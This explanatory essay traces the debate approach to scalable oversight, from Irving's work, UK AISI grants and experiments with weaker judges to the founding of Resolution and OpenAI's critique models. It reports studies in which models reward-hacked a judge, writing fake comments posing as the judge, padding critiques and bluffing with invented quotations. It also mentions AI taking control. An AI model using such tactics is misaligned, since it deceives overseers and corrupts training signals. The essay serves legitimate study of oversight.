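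Irving looked for applicants well outside AI safety. In August, he told users of an online forum for the proof checker Lean about the fund and an invitation-only conference in London that October (Irving, 2025, *UK AI Security Institute Alignment Conference*). He wanted more experts in complexity theory, learning dynamics and software verification to work on safety, including those who had never done so.

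According to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* (2026), the fund received over 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The Institute shortlisted 101 and helped those applicants improve their plans before expert reviewers assessed them. By the time it announced the first 60 grants on 20 February 2026, new backers, including Microsoft and the Australian government, had helped raise the fund to £27 million. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million.

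OpenAI, where debate began, gave £5.6 million of the new money. OpenAI said in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* (2026) that it had no influence over which projects the fund chose. It also said that AI companies have no particular advantage in many kinds of useful research, and that outsiders should explore ideas that don't fit any one company's plans. The money supported independent alignment research in general, so it is weak evidence of OpenAI's interest in debate.

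Debate was prominent in the fund's list of research problems. In *The Alignment Project by UK AISI* (2025), the Institute said that many of the alignment questions focused on scalable oversight and debate because its own teams and collaborators had worked on those areas most. It warned applicants not to take the extra detail as a sign that they were more important.

The most detailed debate problems are in The Alignment Project's *Computational Complexity Theory* (2025). They include:

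- Can a new protocol bring back counterarguments and cross-examination while still avoiding obfuscated arguments?
- Does constructing a good estimator really take exponential time, or can someone find a faster method under reasonable assumptions?
- How can people tell whether several pieces of evidence are independent or all come from the same source?
- Is there a definition of honesty that is weaker than correctness, so that debate can at least return a model's real best guess when nobody can find the right answer?

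Another question was whether prover-estimator debate used the right definition of stability. In 2026, the researchers who corrected the theorem showed that it didn't. This shows why the team wanted outsiders to examine its work, whether or not the published list helped them find the error.

Debate was less prominent among the three grants the Institute highlighted in its announcement. One went to LawZero, a nonprofit founded by AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, for a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. Another went to economists studying incentives and memory in AI systems, and the third to Stanford researchers trying to make training more predictable. Only LawZero's project resembles debate, but its two components do not compete to persuade a judge.

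One grant directly connected to debate supported Chen, Kalai and Xi, three cryptographers at MIT who tried to do without debate. They thought it might be unrealistic to assume that two AI models are equally able and that one of them is truthful. In *How to Avoid Debate*, they took up Irving and Marshall's requirement that results hold even when human judgement is a black box. Other researchers had proved that a single prover can't meet this requirement for every task, so Chen, Kalai and Xi looked for tasks where it can.

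If a few wrong human judgements wouldn't change the answer, the checker can test only a sample of them. Asking several judges and taking the majority answer can make some tasks robust in this way. If the black box has enough mathematical structure and the prover has limited computing power, a single query is enough. The fund also supported another cryptography paper, *Incrementally Verifiable Oracle Aided Computation* (2026), which cites the Institute's posts on debate.

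At OpenAI and DeepMind, people mostly worked on debate by joining Irving's team or collaborating with its members. Through the Institute, a cryptographer could choose a problem from a public list, get paid to work on it, and publish an answer without believing in debate. Measured against the four tests for an agenda's survival, debate had gained staff at a new employer and researchers with no obvious tie to its founder, and they were still working on the original question of how a weaker judge can trust a more capable system.

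But the original method could easily disappear in the process. The team seems to have accepted this. Pfau said another oversight method could replace debate in the safety case and many of the same problems would still matter.

The agenda also still depended on a small group to choose the problems and on the Institute to fund them. Irving and two other members of the Alignment Team left to found Resolution in 2026. The Institute had planned to open a second round of grants that summer, but UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* later told applicants that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026.

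## Do experiments show that debate helps a weaker judge?

Since OpenAI's early experiments, other researchers have tested debate with weaker judges many times, and it has helped in some experiments and not in others. Judges usually benefit when the debaters can quote from a text that the judge can't see. The benefit is smaller and less reliable when the judge can see everything but is less capable than the debaters. Most of these experiments only measure whether a debate helps a judge reach the right verdict. In a few, mostly from 2026, researchers also train AI models on those verdicts, as Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018.

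### The standard design

Experimenters need questions that they can answer but the judge can't. They usually either give the debaters a text that the judge can't see or use a stronger AI model for the debaters than for the judge. One debater argues for the right answer and the other for a wrong one, and the experimenters count how often the judge picks the right one.

They compare this figure with the judge's accuracy without help or under *consultancy*, in which a single adviser argues to the judge unopposed. The adviser defends the right answer half the time and a wrong one otherwise. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced consultancy as a worst case of training on human ratings, in which a model has learned to sound right whether or not it is.

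A judge who always accepted the adviser's answer would be right exactly half the time. More persuasive advisers should therefore make judges less accurate in consultancy, while more persuasive debaters should make them more accurate in debate if lying is harder than refuting a lie.

Consultancy is a fairly easy baseline to beat because AI models usually try to give the right answer. Some researchers prefer *open consultancy*, in which the adviser chooses which answer to defend.

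### Results up to 2024

In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues gave people one argument for each of two answers to a question about a long text. The arguments didn't make people's answers more accurate.

In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired professional writers to add counterarguments to arguments for possible answers. For a question about an alien ship's main concern, one argument was that the ship wanted to deliver its passengers to bounty hunters, and the counterargument was that the story never mentions any. The 16 judges had up to five minutes per judgement and could look at the story. They chose the right answer 74.8% of the time with only the story and some key quotations, and 72.2% of the time when they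 also read both rounds of arguments. The difference was not statistically significant.

Michael and colleagues hid the text from the judge, except for short quotations that the debaters could show. The debaters, most of whom came from New York University's debate team, read science fiction stories averaging about 28,000 characters. Judges were right 84% of the time after debates and 74% after consultancies, and the debates were about a third shorter. The comparison wasn't perfectly controlled, because the researchers added consultancy about four months after they began collecting data.

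The judges' mistakes gave some reason to expect debate to improve with better debaters. In 46% of the errors after debates, the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence. In 52% of the errors after consultancies, the adviser had obscured the evidence, and a more skilled adviser would presumably do that more often. But when Michael and colleagues replaced the human debaters with GPT-4, debate was no better than consultancy.

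Better AI debaters did help in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), which used similar stories and had strong models debate before weaker judges. Debate raised AI judges' accuracy from 48% without help to 76%, and human judges' from 60% to 88%. Judges became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive, but under consultancy they became less accurate as the adviser became more persuasive. However, Julian Michael pointed out in a 2024 talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, that the AI judge had believed its adviser about 90% of the time.

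For *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained debaters by self-play and a judge whose confidence better matched its accuracy. The judge became more accurate as the debaters improved. Debate was the only method they tested that produced a significant improvement of this kind.

All of these successes relied on text hidden from the judge. In *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton, Siegel and colleagues also tested maths, programming and logic problems that the judge could read in full. Debate still did better than ordinary consultancy, but it didn't consistently do better than the judge answering alone. It could lower accuracy when the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model.

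### Programming and logic problems

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) looked more closely at cases without hidden text. They used 976 programming-contest problems and 120 ARC-AGI-2 logic puzzles about patterns in coloured grids. A computer can check the answers to both.

In their version of debate, a proposer solves the problem and defends the solution, while a critic says whether the solution is right and why. A weaker model reads all of this and judges the solution. The baseline is open consultancy, in which the proposer defends the same solution without a critic.

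They scored the judges by *macro-F1*, which averages how well a judge identifies right solutions and how well it identifies wrong ones. A judge that approves everything scores badly, even if most solutions are right.

| Task | Debaters | Judge | Problems solved alone (debater, judge) | Change in score with debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 74%, 65% | +14.0 points |
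| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65%, 52% | −0.2 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 68%, 59% | +1.4 |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 63%, 13% | +14.0 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 61%, 29% | +15.7 |

Debate clearly helped three of the five judges and made no significant difference to the other two. The first result in the table depends partly on how the instructions were worded, since simpler instructions reduced the gain to 7.3 points.

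Where debate helped, the share of wrong solutions that judges approved fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and they rejected right ones about as often as before. This is valuable if developers use the verdicts as training rewards, because rewarding a wrong solution teaches a model that bad reasoning is acceptable.

Elasky and colleagues think that debate works only if the critic is better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checks what the critic says. Neither condition held for the two pairs that didn't benefit. When gpt-oss-20B reached a correct verdict without a critic, it had checked the solution itself in 67–82% of cases. With a critic, it did so in only 16–31%, and tended to summarise the critic's objections instead of checking them. The explanation is plausible, but the researchers acknowledge that five pairs of models aren't enough to establish it.

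Nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement. In the three pairs where debate helped, judges gave the same verdict in 94–99% of cases whether they read the whole debate or only the opening statements.

The experiment also left out an important part of the 2018 game. The critic could agree with the proposer, and the experimenters neither assigned anyone a false answer to defend nor trained the models to win. This made the experiment a better test of whether a second opinion helps a judge than of whether a judge can cope with a skilled liar.

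### Judges who start out wrong

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) studied whether debate can change the minds of judges with mistaken beliefs. They wrote pairs of true and false statements about ten scientific and technological developments that few people know much about. For example, someone who thinks supersonic aircraft never existed will probably also think that US policy in the 1970s dealt only with research into them. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for the true statement and another for the false one. Each had three turns of at most 100 words.

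The researchers recruited 507 people online for five versions of the experiment. In each version, about half of the judges started with the false general belief. In the basic debate version, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, which is consistent with 38 of 92 people answering correctly before the debate and 53 after it. Under consultancy, accuracy fell from about 51% to 49%.

The rise was statistically significant, but the evidence that debate beats consultancy is weaker than that suggests. The debate group started about 10 points behind the consultancy group, and below the 50% expected from guessing. On final answers alone, the debate group led by about 9 points, but the margin of error for groups of this size is around 15 points. Judges who are right only 58% of the time would also be poor supervisors.

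Combining several judges' votes, with more weight for confident ones, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Discussion among the judges after the debate did not improve accuracy further. Judges' confidence did help predict whether they were right. After a debate, 75% of judges who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 were right, but only 28% of judges were that confident.

The AI judges' results varied by model. GPT-5.2 improved from about 85% to 90%, while Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72% to just under 48%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, which may have been chance.

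Carro and colleagues also told AI judges to hold a true or false general belief, to imitate the human judges. GPT-4o then gained about 7 points from debate and Gemini 2.5 Pro about 10, both significant improvements, so the paper's title is too sweeping. Claude Sonnet 4 did badly when told to hold a false belief, falling from 13% to 8%. But the researchers also told the judges to change their minds if the debate gave them good enough reasons, and a model's response to these conflicting instructions may not reveal much about how persuasive the debate was.

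### Training on debates

A judge is much easier to exploit in training than in a single debate, because the debaters can learn its weaknesses over many attempts. In AI training, learning to get a high score without doing the task well is called *reward hacking*. In his 80,000 Hours interview, Irving compared the problem to training a Go program against an opponent of fixed strength. The program soon learns moves that work only against that opponent, and then loses badly to a stronger one.

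*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, tested whether an opponent can prevent reward hacking. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, which here means training a model on an AI judge's verdicts. The researchers trained a model comparable to Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition maths problems. The judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed the same throughout.

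1. Alice solves a problem.
2. Bob, played by the same model as Alice, criticises her solution.
3. The judge votes eight times on whether her final answer is right.
4. Alice's reward is the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's is the rest.

The baseline has no Bob, so the judge sees only Alice's solution. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure progress.

Without Bob, Alice learned to cheat, and her rewards kept rising while her accuracy fell. She began adding comments to her solutions written as if they came from the judge or Bob. About 90% of her solutions contained such comments 30% of the way through training. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 during training.

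With Bob, Alice's accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without him, and then stayed near its peak. Training directly on the correct answers reached 77.3%. The two-point gain is modest, but the stability matters more because when nobody knows the right answers, developers can't tell when a model has started to get worse and training should stop.

The comparison isn't entirely even. To keep training stable with two players, the researchers made each update to the model a quarter of the size, and only half of the training went into Alice's solutions. Slower training may have delayed some of the cheating, though it wouldn't necessarily explain the higher peak.

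Bob also learned to exploit the judge's preference for long answers. In early trials, his critiques grew longer until he won almost every debate. The researchers stopped this by limiting his critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words, which also made it harder for him to explain subtle mistakes. They think debate training will normally teach models to fool the judge unless developers restrict the players.

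The researchers then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its replies to under 50 words. Bob began to bluff, often inventing quotations or falsely claiming that Alice had misread the question. The judge was more accurate when Alice could reply to him, although she used a lot of capital letters and accusations. Letting her reply made no difference to the normal judge's accuracy.

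In another experiment, Kenton and colleagues rewarded Bob for leading the judge to the correct verdict, whether or not Alice was right. A version of Bob trained to give his own verdicts learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones, but the version that had to convince the judge improved only slowly. An AI system may therefore recognise the truth and still struggle to convince a weaker judge. The researchers suspect that this judge was too hard to sway or too inconsistent for Bob to learn from.

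They also describe a similar experiment by another group, with a smaller model and easier maths problems. The solver's answers improved, but the critic learned to win with baseless objections.

In 2026, the research group Arcadia Alignment used a cheaper method to imitate training. It had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 50 solutions to each of 28 questions and 50 critiques of each solution. The researchers selected the solutions that a weaker judge scored highest, much as training would favour them. On programming questions, this selection lowered accuracy when the judge saw only the solutions, and adding a critic prevented this drop. Also selecting the most effective critiques made no clear difference, though 28 questions were too few to detect a small one.

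In their early trials, by contrast, Kenton and colleagues found that a critic that didn't learn was no better than no critic. The two results may be compatible if a fixed critic is good enough at first but stops working once the solver has learned its weaknesses.

### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement between experiments comes from whether the judge could read the text. A judge who has never seen a story can learn a lot from one well-chosen quotation, and debaters who have read the whole story have good reason to provide it, so debate works partly as a way to look things up. But advisers in the 2023 consultancy experiment could quote as much text per round as two debaters combined, and their judges still did 10 points worse than judges of debates. Having an opponent must have helped too, unless the imperfect controls explain the difference.

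Advanced AI systems may have both kinds of advantage over their supervisors. A system may have read a million lines of code that its supervisors don't have time to read, or understand something they wouldn't grasp even after reading everything. The experiments are encouraging about the first advantage but much less so about the second.

A study that compares debate only with consultancy, in which an adviser has to lie half the time, may make debate look more useful than it is, because consultancy is easier to beat than a judge working alone. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues found in 2024 that debate could outperform consultancy without reliably outperforming a judge working alone.

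Judges' prior knowledge also matters. In the study by Carro and colleagues, AI judges started at around 85% accuracy, probably because their training data included the relevant facts, while human judges started at 41% and had much more room to improve. The AI judges in Khan and colleagues' experiment couldn't have known the answers in advance, and they benefited a lot from debate. It is therefore too early to conclude that people judge debates better than AI models do. This matters because developers would like AI models to do most of the judging.

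Results about judging may also not carry over to training. Elasky and colleagues found that rebuttals didn't change the verdicts, but Kenton and colleagues found that they helped during training with a weakened judge. Making the judge even slightly harder to trick may have a larger effect over many training steps.

### Are the experiments strong enough?

Irving doesn't think this kind of experiment can settle the main theoretical problem with debate, obfuscated arguments. In a 2025 comment on his post with Brown-Cohen, he wrote that later experiments on scalable oversight had been "too underpowered in various ways to detect the problem".

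The experiment needs questions where the honest debater knows that the opponent is wrong but can't find the flaw in the opponent's argument, and a dishonest debater with the skill and space to construct such an argument. Adding participants wouldn't be enough, because on a reading-comprehension question the honest debater can usually find a passage that settles the matter, and 100-word turns leave little room for a long, confusing argument.

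Barnes replied that she would like to see well-informed, well-trained judges who engage deeply with each debate. She also wanted researchers to set a higher standard of success, asking whether judges get the right answer very reliably rather than whether debate beats a baseline by a statistically significant margin. Testing for significance takes many debates, so researchers must keep each one cheap and shallow. Irving agreed. In 2019, the OpenAI team had aimed for judges who were right more than 90% of the time. None of the later studies with human judges described here reached that figure, though Khan and colleagues came closest, at 88%.

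Irving and Barnes wrote these comments before the 2026 studies, but those studies don't answer the objection. Elasky and colleagues say the theory of obfuscated arguments doesn't directly apply to their format, and Carro and colleagues used simple factual statements.

The maths experiment at Google DeepMind comes closer, because a solution may contain a mistake that Bob can't find. One version of his instructions told him, in that case, to direct the judge to the part that most needed checking. But the researchers don't report how often Bob lost because he couldn't find a mistake. The judge also had to decide whether Alice's final answer was right, even if her reasoning was wrong. If Bob exposed a flaw in the reasoning, the judge might still have to solve the problem itself, which removes some of the advantage debate is supposed to provide.

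The debates are also very short. Irving told 80,000 Hours in mid-2026 that models couldn't sustain adversarial reasoning for more than a couple of turns before their accuracy declined and the argument broke down. People can debate for hours and exchange dozens or hundreds of points. The 2026 results partly fit his description. Rebuttals didn't help the judges in Elasky and colleagues' experiment. In Arcadia Alignment's experiment, rebuttals improved results on programming and logic questions but lowered accuracy on formal proofs. Models have improved quickly since Irving's interview, so they may already be able to sustain longer debates.

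Debate is attractive in theory because it can narrow a large dispute to a single step that the judge can check, but this takes many rounds. Short debates with one critique and one reply can't test it, so both the good and the disappointing results are weak evidence about longer debates. In his 2025 comments, Irving said the AI Security Institute hoped to encourage more experiments with people and build datasets designed to bring out obfuscated arguments.

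## What changed when Irving left government in 2026 together with colleagues?

Irving had moved to DeepMind and then to the AI Security Institute alone, but when he left the Institute in 2026, he founded a nonprofit with colleagues. They launched it on 10 June as Sequent and renamed it Resolution two weeks later. They said they changed the name because a friend and former colleague had launched a formal verification startup called Sequent about a month before they did.

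### Why he left, and who went with him

Irving left for family reasons. He told 80,000 Hours that it was better for his partner to be back in the US, and that he can do his work only in London or the San Francisco Bay Area. In *Reflections on AISI*, he called the Institute his favourite job so far and said he would stay on as an adviser. He also wrote that his reasons for joining still held, so there is no sign that he left over a disagreement about research.

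Irving moved to California for family reasons, but he started a research organisation there after changing his mind about independent research. When he left DeepMind, he thought that most of the safety work he would want to do belonged in AI companies, which have the strongest models. He now calls this "a bad take". Some work needs a company's resources, but he thinks that people in companies easily come to see that work as all that matters, partly through groupthink. His own job had also become broader. At first, he spent about 80% of his technical advising on safety cases. By the end, he spent about 20% on alignment and the rest on most of the Institute's other research.

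Irving and six others founded Resolution. Two came with him from the Institute's Alignment Team: Jacob Pfau, who had worked with him on the debate safety case, and Alex Holness-Tofts, who led strategy and operations for the Alignment Project, according to MATS's *Alex Holness-Tofts*. The other four, Daniel Murfet, Jesse Hoogland, Stan van Wingerden and Marco Cozzi, came from Timaeus, a nonprofit known for *singular learning theory*, which uses geometry to study how a neural network's behaviour develops during training. More researchers from both groups joined them.

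Irving left with colleagues, but most of the founders were not debate researchers. Jonah Brown-Cohen, who led much of the recent work on debate protocols, stayed at Google DeepMind.

### Money and staff

At its launch, Resolution aimed to have 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years, many of them in Berkeley, and to raise an initial $100 million to $150 million. It soon announced a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder. The grant took six weeks from first conversation to confirmation. $108 million is certain, and the other $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing power the research needs.

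The grant will pay for salaries well above those at most nonprofits and universities, for the use of AI models, and for small and medium-sized experiments. Resolution doesn't plan any large training runs. A small part will fund research elsewhere.

Resolution hired quickly. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 445* reported that it had nearly 30 staff after its first couple of months, and an advertisement on Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board* mentioned growing to more than 60 within six months.

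### The case for one large organisation

The founders think AI companies may develop superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, in the next few years. They don't expect the companies' safety experiments to give good reason for confidence before that happens. They don't know of any single approach that would probably succeed, so they want to try several at once and let each fill gaps in the others.

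That requires frequent contact. If separate organisations exchange ideas every six months and superintelligence is three years away, they get about six exchanges. People who work in the same building can have that many in a week. The founders say they noticed this when the Alignment Team and Timaeus worked together.

Size should also help with security. Companies may keep their strongest models from the public for long periods, and are unlikely to share them with outsiders who can't protect them. Protection is expensive, but a large organisation can spread the cost over many projects. The founders also expect to spend heavily on AI models, and think one large organisation can raise this money more easily than several small ones.

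Irving and his colleagues could have had the models and the security by joining an AI company. One reason they didn't was that "we might need to yell". If they find only obstacles in their research, it is easier to say so loudly from outside a company.

The other reason was what they call a pull to uniformity. They believe most safety research at AI companies has narrowed to a few approaches, nearly all based on experiments, and that even people hired to do something else end up working on urgent problems with current models. Irving's time at DeepMind, when his team put more effort into a chatbot than into debate, may be an example.

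Irving told 80,000 Hours that the launch post had badly worded its point about yelling, because it made yelling sound like something Resolution might do at the end. He wants Resolution to publish obstacles as well as successes throughout, and to value both equally. Complexity theorists already do this. For example, relativisation, which debate researchers use to rule out unsuitable proofs, is one of three famous barriers to settling whether P equals NP, the field's best-known open question.

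Jack Clark, a cofounder of Anthropic, also saw value in this independence, writing in *Import AI 461* that organisations like this one could raise the alarm if the leading companies did something dangerous.

Resolution's independence has limits, though. It needs the companies' models, and may need permission to use the strongest ones. It has a single funder for now and hopes to raise much larger sums later. It expects the OpenAI Foundation and people made rich by Anthropic's stock market listing to bring a lot of new money into AI safety. Resolution could still criticise a company, but doing so could put its access to models or funding at risk.

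A large organisation can also drift toward uniformity. The founders try to prevent this by giving a handful of research directors a lot of freedom over what their teams study and whom they hire. All the directors report to Irving, so their freedom depends a good deal on his willingness to support work he doesn't believe in.

The founders also worry that Resolution's size may worsen the shortage of researchers with enough experience to start a new team, because it is recruiting the same people. This shortage already makes it hard for funders to spend their money well. Resolution also doesn't plan to hire researchers who still need a lot of mentoring, which could leave them with fewer opportunities, even though the founders think the field needs their new ideas. The founders hope to make up for some of this by publishing openly, sharing their tools and supporting smaller organisations, but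 Timaeus's merger into Resolution has already left the field with one fewer independent group.

### Debate as one bet among several

In 2025, the Alignment Team wanted to "dramatically scale up" research on debate for superintelligence, as Buhl and colleagues put it. A year later, debate was one item in a list of five broad research areas:

- **Scalable oversight** includes debate, amplification and "scientist AI".
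- **Learning theory** studies what neural networks learn and how they change during training.
- **Heuristic arguments** are ways to work out from a model's internal mechanisms what it knows and how likely it is to do something rare.
- **Game theory** includes designing rules under which players who pursue their own interests still produce good results.
- **Personas** are clusters of traits that tend to appear together in a model's behaviour.

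By late June, Irving was also listing philosophy and *agent foundations*, the search for a basic theory of how minds and goal-directed systems work. Jeremy Gillen later announced a five-person agent foundations team in *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*. The team's first projects are about concepts, trust and the foundations of game theory.

Irving hasn't given up on debate, but he no longer expects it or any other method to be enough on its own. When 80,000 Hours asked him which technique would eventually work, he guessed some combination of scalable oversight, personas and an understanding of how models learn.

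Persona research comes from odd experimental results. When researchers trained a model to write code with security holes, it also began to praise dictators, apparently because it had learned from human writing that bad traits go together. Good traits seem to spread in a similar way. If developers understood these links, they might preserve a model's good character as it becomes more capable.

Learning theory and persona research might show which of a model's character traits a developer can change, and when in training. They wouldn't show which changes are improvements once the model knows more than its supervisors. Debate and other oversight methods are supposed to provide that judgement.

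### Equilibria that training can't reach

Debate also needs help from the other areas. Theorists can prove that a debate game has an equilibrium in which the debaters are honest, but Resolution points out that such a proof is useless if practical training never reaches that equilibrium.

Rock-paper-scissors shows how that can happen. At equilibrium, both players choose each move with equal probability. But suppose each player learns by switching to whatever would have beaten the opponent's last move. If both start with rock, they switch to paper, then scissors, then back to rock, and repeat this forever. Two debaters could cycle in much the same way, with Bob learning to expose one of Alice's tricks just as she moves on to the next.

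Lechner and colleagues discuss two earlier papers whose learning methods lead debaters to an equilibrium, but only when their play is averaged over all of training. The rock-paper-scissors players also reach equilibrium on average, since each plays every move a third of the time. But a developer who stops training and uses the latest version would get a player that always makes the same move. The two papers also assume that the equilibrium answer is correct.

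Lechner and colleagues also give a more general reason to study learning. Debate theory usually assumes that AI systems know more than people because they can do larger calculations. Lechner and colleagues think it more likely that AI will be ahead because it has learned things about the world that people haven't. For example, AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, seems to solve a problem that is extremely hard in general, probably because it has learned what natural proteins are like. If most of AI's advantage is of this kind, proofs about debaters with unlimited computing power leave out much of what matters.

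Theorists can make an equilibrium easier to reach by changing the rules. Li and colleagues say that training should be much more stable under their protocol, where honesty is a dominant strategy, than under prover-estimator debate, where Bob's best strategy depends on Alice's. That is plausible because neither debater has to keep adjusting to the other's changing strategy. But a dishonest Alice may still win nearly every debate, so training would need many debates to detect the small advantage of honesty.

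Irving described two ways training could go wrong. The rules might have no good equilibrium, so that enough training always produces a bad model. Or there might be both good and bad equilibria, and the path of training would decide which one the model reaches. He suggested studying the second case by training a small model many times and saving perhaps 1,000 versions of it, to map where the paths branch. Researchers could then look for warning signs just before a branch and concentrate their supervision there. He told 80,000 Hours that he had thought much less about such paths at OpenAI.

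### From recruiting people to automating research

At the Institute, the Alignment Project tried to speed up research by paying outside experts to join in. Irving described Resolution's plan as "pivoting more to the machines." It will still hire people, but it will also spend heavily on AI models that do research.

Irving thinks AI models are better suited to theory than to experiments, because they are best at tasks whose results a computer can check, such as proofs. As evidence that the time was right, the launch post cited the rapid improvement in coding agents since late 2025 and the recent disproof, with frontier models, of a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Irving also said that AI companies do hardly any theory, so Resolution would add something new. That is less true of debate, since Google DeepMind still employs Brown-Cohen.

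Proofs don't remove the need for judgement. According to the launch post, choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, and AI models were not yet as good at it as the best researchers. The original prover-estimator theorem, for example, contained a mistake. A computer could probably have shown that the proof didn't work, but somebody still had to think of the better definition of stability that fixed the theorem. Irving imagines people trying out definitions while AI models suggest theorems, prove them and look for counterexamples.

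Some of the automation is ordinary engineering, such as having one company's model check the work of another's, but the founders aren't confident that it will work in time. *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a paper Irving co-wrote, came out the month before the launch.

Irving gave 80,000 Hours one reason why automating safety research is more dangerous than automating work on AI's abilities. If 20% of new models turned out weak and 20% turned out unsafe, developers would notice the weak ones and fix them. But an unsafe superintelligent model might take control, and then they couldn't try again.

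If AI models produce most of Resolution's research, its researchers will also face the problem that debate was meant to solve, because they will have to judge work they can't fully check. The Alignment Team's 2025 safety case relied on debate to make such research trustworthy, but debate isn't ready for that.

### Results and criticism up to December 2026

Resolution appears to have published no debate research of its own by early December 2026. Irving co-authored the prover-estimator paper, which was revised in July, but that project began well before he left the Institute. The papers by Li and colleagues and by Lechner and colleagues address the training problem that Resolution emphasises, but neither has an author from Resolution. The organisation was six months old and had spent much of that time hiring, so it is too early to tell how much of its money will go to debate.

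There has been little outside criticism either. Most comments on Resolution's launch post on the forum LessWrong were friendly. One reader recommended adding research on alignment targets, the goals that a very capable AI should have.

The most serious reservations came from people who were joining. Gillen had worried that work on automating alignment research might also make AI more capable and leave the world less time to prepare. Gillen's best guess was that Resolution would make the best use of existing abilities without improving them, but the team did not want joining to be taken as an endorsement of everything else at Resolution. Gillen also thinks that most safety research, including the team's own, will probably help little if superintelligence comes soon, and that delaying superintelligence is generally more important.

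## What continued without Irving?

Irving has left three organisations where he worked on debate. At OpenAI, his colleagues stopped working on it within about a year of his departure. Google DeepMind has published more on debate since he left than it did while he was there. He left the AI Security Institute only in 2026, so it's too early to say how much of the work will continue there.

### OpenAI: from debates to critiques

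When Irving left OpenAI, Christiano had to take over the alignment team. In *AMA*, a 2021 online question-and-answer session, Christiano wrote that he would probably have left sooner otherwise, because he wanted to do more theoretical work. Irving's departure may therefore have kept the debate project going a little longer.

The debate work at OpenAI didn't last. Barnes and Christiano published their account of obfuscated arguments in December 2020. Around the same time, OpenAI announced that Amodei was leaving after nearly five years, and Christiano left at the end of January 2021. Irving, who had written the 2018 paper with Amodei and Christiano, had already left, and Barnes soon moved on to other work at the company.

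The departures were only part of the reason. Barnes told AXRP that she and Christiano had seen enough obfuscated arguments that they decided to try something else, though she hoped someone would check whether people can tell such arguments from honest ones. The two also thought they would now learn more from machine learning experiments or theory than from further debates between people, which the team had specialised in.

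Barnes had never really expected developers to train AI systems with debate, and she thought Christiano hadn't either. They saw it mainly as a convenient way to study amplification, a related method that relies on subquestions. Acting out amplification with 30 subquestions takes 30 people, none of whom should know the whole context, while a debate takes only two debaters and a judge. If a liar can win the debate, amplification probably has a matching flaw. Barnes suspected that Irving took the idea of using debate more seriously. She saw the detailed rules mostly as a way to find out which problems were deep, and the team had found a deep problem by late 2020.

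Christiano's next idea, *imitative generalisation*, was meant for knowledge that debate handles badly. A model may know something only from a pattern across millions of examples, and no debater can go through them all for a judge. Researchers would instead search for human-readable notes on what the model has learned, and keep notes that people find plausible and that help them predict accurately. For example, if the notes on a model that recognises photographs of huskies show that it relies on snow in the background, a person will be suspicious. If the notes describe a boat detector as an ear detector, anyone who relies on them will label dogs wrongly.

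The team continued under Jan Leike, who had come from DeepMind, where he had worked on recursive reward modelling. In this approach, AI systems help people evaluate other AI systems. For example, one system proposes a plan, another names the plan's biggest weakness, and a person decides how serious the weakness is. Leike pointed out at the time that this can look a lot like debate.

OpenAI's later work on model-written critiques developed from both ideas. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues trained language models to point out flaws in summaries by imitating human-written critiques. Saunders had built the website for Barnes and Christiano's debates, and co-author Long Ouyang had been one of the main researchers on the 2019 debate project.

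People who saw the model's critiques found about 50% more flaws than people working alone. They were also 50% more likely to find the intended flaw in summaries written to mislead. Less encouragingly, models seemed to recognise some flaws that they couldn't explain, and Saunders and colleagues saw no clear sign that this gap was shrinking in larger models. In a debate, such a gap would hurt the honest side much as obfuscated arguments do.

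In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues moved from summaries to code. They paid contractors to hide subtle bugs in code that ChatGPT had written, so that the contractors would know what a good critique should mention. The contractors then rated several critiques of the same code, and the researchers used the ratings to train a critic based on GPT-4. The critic caught more of the hidden bugs than human reviewers, who typically spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code. When the bugs were ChatGPT's own mistakes, raters preferred the critic's critiques to human ones 63% of the time.

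The critic also reported bugs that didn't exist. Contractors working with it caught about as many bugs as it did alone and made fewer false reports.

The critique projects kept debate's original question but dropped most of the game's structure. A model wrote an answer, a critic objected, and a person decided. The model could not reply, so the person had to notice if the critic invented a bug. The critic also learned to please human raters rather than to beat an opponent, as a debater does. McAleese and colleagues described earlier debate experiments as valuable work in a "toy setting" and said researchers now had to prove such methods on realistic tasks.

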